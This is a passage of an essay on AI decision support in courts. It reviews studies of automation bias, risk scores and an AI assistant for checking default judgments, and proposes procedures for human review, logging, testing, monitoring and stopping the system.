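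Risk scores can clearly affect sentencing in some places. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of over 50,000 convictions for drug offences, fraud and larceny in Virginia. Judges who used risk scores imposed markedly less jail time, but still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss other research on Virginia, which found that the effect of the recommendations weakened over time.

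American judges' readiness to override risk scores is only weak evidence of how judges elsewhere will treat flags. Judges may respond differently to a flag because it marks a possible mistake of their own, rather than estimating what a defendant may do. A judge in Shanghai who ignores a warning can also be investigated if a major error follows, and the judges in these studies faced no comparable pressure.

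### When the advice is wrong

An average improvement can hide cases in which AI advice made a good decision worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI estimate in front of them.

The AI improved the experts' performance overall. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right before seeing the AI's advice gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting mistakes larger. On average, the AI's estimate had almost as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own earlier estimate, and more when time was short. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

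Rosbach and colleagues describe a simple way to measure this influence, which would also work for sentences:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a prosecutor first thinks of 24 months, sees a prediction of 36 and recommends 33, the weight is 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the prosecutor ignored the prediction, and 1 means the prosecutor adopted it completely. A high weight is not necessarily a mistake, since the prediction may be right.

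One possible remedy is to explain the AI's weaknesses. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested one kind of explanation on 48 people in the United States with no special expertise. The participants decided whether to grant parole, using profiles adapted from court data. They made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The researchers chose the recommendations so that half were right, and generated the charts with random numbers.

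Participants agreed with the AI in 58.9% of decisions without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who ignored the AI would have agreed with it half the time, so the recommendations raised agreement by about nine points without the chart, although they contained no useful information. Accuracy stayed close to 60% throughout.

Daish and colleagues also report that decisions became fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates was 26.6 points when the participant decided alone, 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with the chart. However, such gaps shrink when people make more decisions, because luck has less effect. A participant with a 60% chance of being right about every candidate would have average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the same three conditions from luck alone. The researchers concluded from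 an earlier simulation that the different numbers of questions would not distort the results, but those differences could account for most of the improvement.

The chart also lowered the tool's usability score from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100. Even an accurate chart of this kind would only show the AI's bias in general, not whether the recommendation in front of the participant was wrong.

### Checking default judgments in Los Angeles

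Explanations help reviewers more when they lead them to the evidence. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system that does this in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. A court gives a default judgment when the defendant has not responded. Only 6% of defendants in Los Angeles debt cases respond, so usually nobody points out errors in the creditor's documents.

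The court's staff receive up to 30,000 requests for such judgments a year and spend about four minutes on each. The researchers examined 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4%, the court should have refused judgment because of a major defect, such as the creditor suing too late. In 10%, the court should have reduced the sum, and in 32%, the creditor should first have corrected its papers.

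The assistant uses GPT-4.1 to check each legal requirement separately. The model first selects relevant quotations and tables from the file. Software then looks for them in the original documents and discards any it cannot find. After this check, the model recommends whether to treat the requirement as satisfied, with links to the passages.

The researchers tested the assistant with 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, either with or without the assistant. Students who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate in judging the requirements and took 26% less time on each. The table gives the results for the five requirements that some cases failed. The numbers of defects found were calculated from the published rates.

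| Requirement | Defects | Found without AI | Found with AI | Share of rejections that were right, without AI | Share of rejections that were right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit for suing | 32 | 29 | 31 | 41% | 57% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 34% | 57% |
| Sum requested matches the original claim | 18 | 11 | 17 | 46% | 49% |
| Balance of the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 | 30% | 57% |
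| Who has owned the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12% | 21% |

In total, the students found about 67 of the 89 defects without the assistant and 75 with it. Wrong rejections, where they saw a defect that wasn't there, changed more, falling from about 128 to 70. Most of the benefit therefore came from fewer wrong rejections, which is also what a court needs when most flags are false.

In the study, students who had the AI assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that students without it got right. They also had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, while the court's staff have much less time and no standard checklist. The study is good evidence for checks of facts and documents, but much weaker evidence for checks of legal reasoning. The assistant did not help the students find more defects in the history of the debt's ownership, which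 required the most reasoning.

### Whether human review makes a bad system look safe

Requiring a person to approve every flag may do harm if it reassures everyone without catching the system's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight, and argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies rely on. People follow wrong advice, reject good advice, and often trust a system more when it gives an explanation, even a wrong one. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

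Green also argues that requiring a human check can protect the people who chose a system from blame for its errors. Police in Detroit arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they had not chosen the system.

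Green finds a similar problem in *State v. Loomis*, the case about the secret risk score. The court allowed the score partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. But there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court needs to know that the changes are improvements.

Public confidence is poor evidence that human reviewers are doing their job, because people outside the courts may not notice when a review is superficial. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 people judged decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants thought a decision by an algorithm alone was less fair than one by a human. The difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, though among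 Black liberals it only shrank. The paper warns of "human-washing", in which a nominal human check makes a flawed process acceptable.

Green would require an agency to justify a system in writing before using it, with evidence that it improves people's decisions and that the planned oversight works. The agency could use the system only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Green would not remove people from decisions or ban all algorithms.

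The best answer to Green on checking judgments would be a trial in which reviewers with the system found more real errors than reviewers without it, and did not accept too many false flags. The Los Angeles study comes close to this for documents, although it used students. The Dane County experiment did not show the improvement Green asks for, so on this evidence that court has no good reason to use the scores.

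The objection is also stronger for some flags than for others. Green notes that judging whether an algorithm's prediction is right can be harder than making the prediction yourself. This applies to a predicted sentence of 36 months because it gives the reviewer little to check. But a flag that names a fact, a document and an article may take far less time to check than the reviewer would have needed to find the error. Courts should therefore require much stronger evidence before using deviation alerts than before using citation checks.

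### Reviewing one flag

Both Wu and Lin and Green suggest having people form a view before they see the AI's. For a flag about a court's reasoning, the review could proceed in this order:

1. The reviewer reads the judgment and the relevant parts of the file without seeing the flag.
2. The reviewer records whether there seems to be an error, what it is and how certain they are. The software saves this answer so that nobody can change it later.
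3. The reviewer opens the flag.
4. The reviewer checks the facts in the original documents, not in the model's summary, and checks the legal rule in the version that applied at the time.
5. The reviewer accepts the flag, rejects it or records that the file cannot settle the question, and gives reasons.

In the taxi driver's case, a careful reviewer might write at the second step that the altered judgment does not address the violence at the hospital. The reviewer then sees a flag for a missing conviction for obstruction, but still has to check who the driver hit, whether that person was carrying out an official duty, and what the article on obstruction requires. If the driver hit another patient, the flag may be wrong even though the reviewer had noticed the same gap.

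The first answer affects what the reviewer should do next:

| First view | What the system reports | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| No error | An error | Looks for what the first reading missed, and rejects the flag if the documents do not support it |
| An error | The same error | Checks it anyway, because both may have made the same mistake |
| An error | A different error | Checks both |
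| An error | Nothing | Checks the error and, if it is real, records that the system missed it |

The situation in the last row can occur only if reviewers also receive unflagged judgments, as in the silent trial. In the earlier example with 1,160 flags, adding one unflagged judgment for every five flagged ones would give reviewers 232 more judgments, which would take 116 hours at 30 minutes each.

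In a draft check, the finished draft already contains the judge's first view, so the court only has to save a copy before the judge runs the check. Some flags do not need the full procedure. For example, if a citation check reports that a precedent does not exist, the reviewer can look it up.

Having reviewers form their own view first will not remove automation bias. The pathology experts had also answered alone first, and some still abandoned a correct answer two weeks later. Reviewers who change their first answer should therefore have to cite a document or rule that supports the change. "The system found an error" is not a reason, and neither is the model's own explanation, which may not describe what led to the flag.

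Reasons for rejecting a flag matter just as much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss a study of 62 judges who could override a risk score. Some improved on the score, apparently by making good use of details it did not include, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, and were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although having such an address was a poor predictor of risk. Without the reasons, a court could not tell a useful rejection from a prejudiced one.

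### Time, authority and rewards

This procedure only works if the reviewer has time for it. In the Los Angeles study, trained research assistants took an average of 14.1 minutes to check a case, compared with four minutes for court staff. Even if AI reduced the research assistants' time by 26%, as it did for the students, a careful check would still take more than ten minutes. If a court gives reviewers four minutes because they have AI, they are likely to give their approval without checking carefully.

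Small lapses by reviewers matter when most flags are false. If reviewers in the earlier example accept all 180 real errors but also 7% of the 980 false flags, they will confirm 249 flags, of which 69 (28%) will be wrong. If prosecutors treat every confirmed flag as a definite error, they could challenge dozens of correct judgments.

The reviewer needs the authority to reject an AI flag without a superior's permission. If rejecting a flag requires a memo and a signature while accepting it takes one click, reviewers will accept too many. They should give the same kind of reasons whether they accept or reject a flag.

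Courts should not reward reviewers for agreeing with the system, for the number of flags they confirm or for calling warnings helpful. They should not set a minimum rate of disagreement either, although some of the guidance Green examined treats frequent agreement as a sign that humans are not really deciding. If nearly all the flags of one type are right, reviewers should accept nearly all of them.

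A court can measure reviewers' judgment directly by including some flags that the court knows are false. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) used a similar method, asking education experts to review student work with a deliberately wrong score. They varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, and whether they said it came from a person or AI. A court could test in the same way whether reviewers accept false flags more readily when the flags call for a heavier sentence. It should tell reviewers in advance that some flags are tests, and remove the test flags before anyone can act on them.

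### Overseeing the whole system

A reviewer who sees one flag at a time cannot tell that the system has begun to miss a whole type of error. Banks (2026) concludes in *Judges-in-the-loop?* that overseeing high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act is too large a task for the judges who use them to do alone. A court needs a separate team to oversee the system, with at least one experienced judge, someone who understands the software and someone who can analyse the results. Judges and reviewers should be able to report problems directly to this team.

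The team's most basic tool is a log of every check. It should include the text of the judgment, the documents the model received, the model's version and instructions, the version of the law it used, and its output. If the model flagged a problem, the log should also include the reviewer's first view, final decision and reasons, and what happened to the case afterwards. Access to the log should be limited, because drafts are confidential and court leaders could use it to pressure judges.

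The court should use a fixed version of the model and not let the supplier replace it without notice. After any update, the team should retest the system on a set of judgments with known errors and a set of correct ones. Changes to the instructions, the legal database or the software that extracts text also count as updates, because any of them can change the results.

The team should compare the old and new versions by type of error as well as by total. If the old version found 180 of 200 known errors and the new one finds 182, the new one may find 14 more errors in fines but overlook 12 missing charges that the old one found. The court would then have lost help it needs with missing charges in return for help with fines, which simple rules can check. The team should decide in advance what loss it will accept for each type of error. It should also keep the test judgments away from the people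 who adjust the system, and add new judgments regularly.

### Checking the judgments without flags

Tests on known errors cannot reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to include. To find these, someone has to read judgments the AI did not flag, but a small random sample provides little evidence.

The silent trial had the same problem. With 20 errors among 8,840 unflagged judgments, each error has a 94.3% chance of being missed by a random sample of 500. The chance of missing all 20 is 0.943 to the power of 20, or about 31%. In that case, the team would have spent 250 hours reading without finding an error.

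The team would need to read about 1,230 judgments, which would take 615 hours, to have a 95% chance of coming across at least one of the 20 errors. The reviewer would still have to recognise the error.

The team can combine samples over time. If it reads 500 unflagged judgments every three months and the court's work stays the same, after a year it will have read 2,000 out of 35,360. These should contain four or five of the 80 missed errors, and the chance that they contain none is below 1%. But if the court updates the model halfway through the year, the team can learn little about the new version from the earlier samples.

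It also helps to check the kinds of cases where missed errors are most likely, such as rare offences, cases without a defence lawyer and cases where the facts could support several charges. If 15 of the 20 errors were among 1,500 judgments of these kinds, a sample of 500 of them would contain five errors on average. The team could not use this result to estimate the error rate for the whole court, so it should also keep a smaller random sample.

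Successful appeals, protests and retrials provide further examples with little extra work. When a higher court corrects a judgment, the team can check the log to see whether the system flagged the error and, if so, why nobody acted on the flag.

### Stopping the system and reopening cases

One named person should have the power to stop the system immediately, without asking the supplier or the official who bought it, because both have reasons to keep it running. This person should also be able to stop one type of check and leave the others on. For example, if the system begins to misread the law on repeat offenders, the court can turn off that check and still use the system to find invented citations.

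The team should write the stopping rules before the system goes into use. A new version that fails a test should stay out of service. The court should stop a check if its log fails, if it uses the wrong version of a law, or if a false flag leads someone to change a correct judgment and the same fault could affect other cases.

Sudden changes in the number of confirmed flags are another warning sign. If the 1,160 flags in the example arrive over three months, reviewers will see about 90 a week and should confirm about 14. Chance alone would very rarely reduce that to four. A jump to 40 deserves just as much attention, because it could mean that the court is making more mistakes or that reviewers have stopped checking. The team can read a sample of the confirmed flags to find out which.

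Stopping the system does not help people whose cases it has already affected. Suppose the team finds that for six weeks the system used an old sentencing range for bribery. The log should identify every bribery judgment checked in that time. Independent lawyers first reread the cases in which someone accepted a flag based on the old range, starting with those of people in prison. They also need to check drafts that judges changed, because the issued judgments will not show that a flag led to the change.

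The team then runs the corrected check on the other bribery judgments, since the old range may also have hidden real errors. If a lawyer confirms that the fault may have affected a result, the court tells the defence and the prosecutors what went wrong and which formal routes are still open. If the ten days for an appeal or protest have passed, the correction may require a retrial. Before it starts using the system, the court should decide who will do this work and who will pay for it, including the cost of a lawyer for any defendant who has none.
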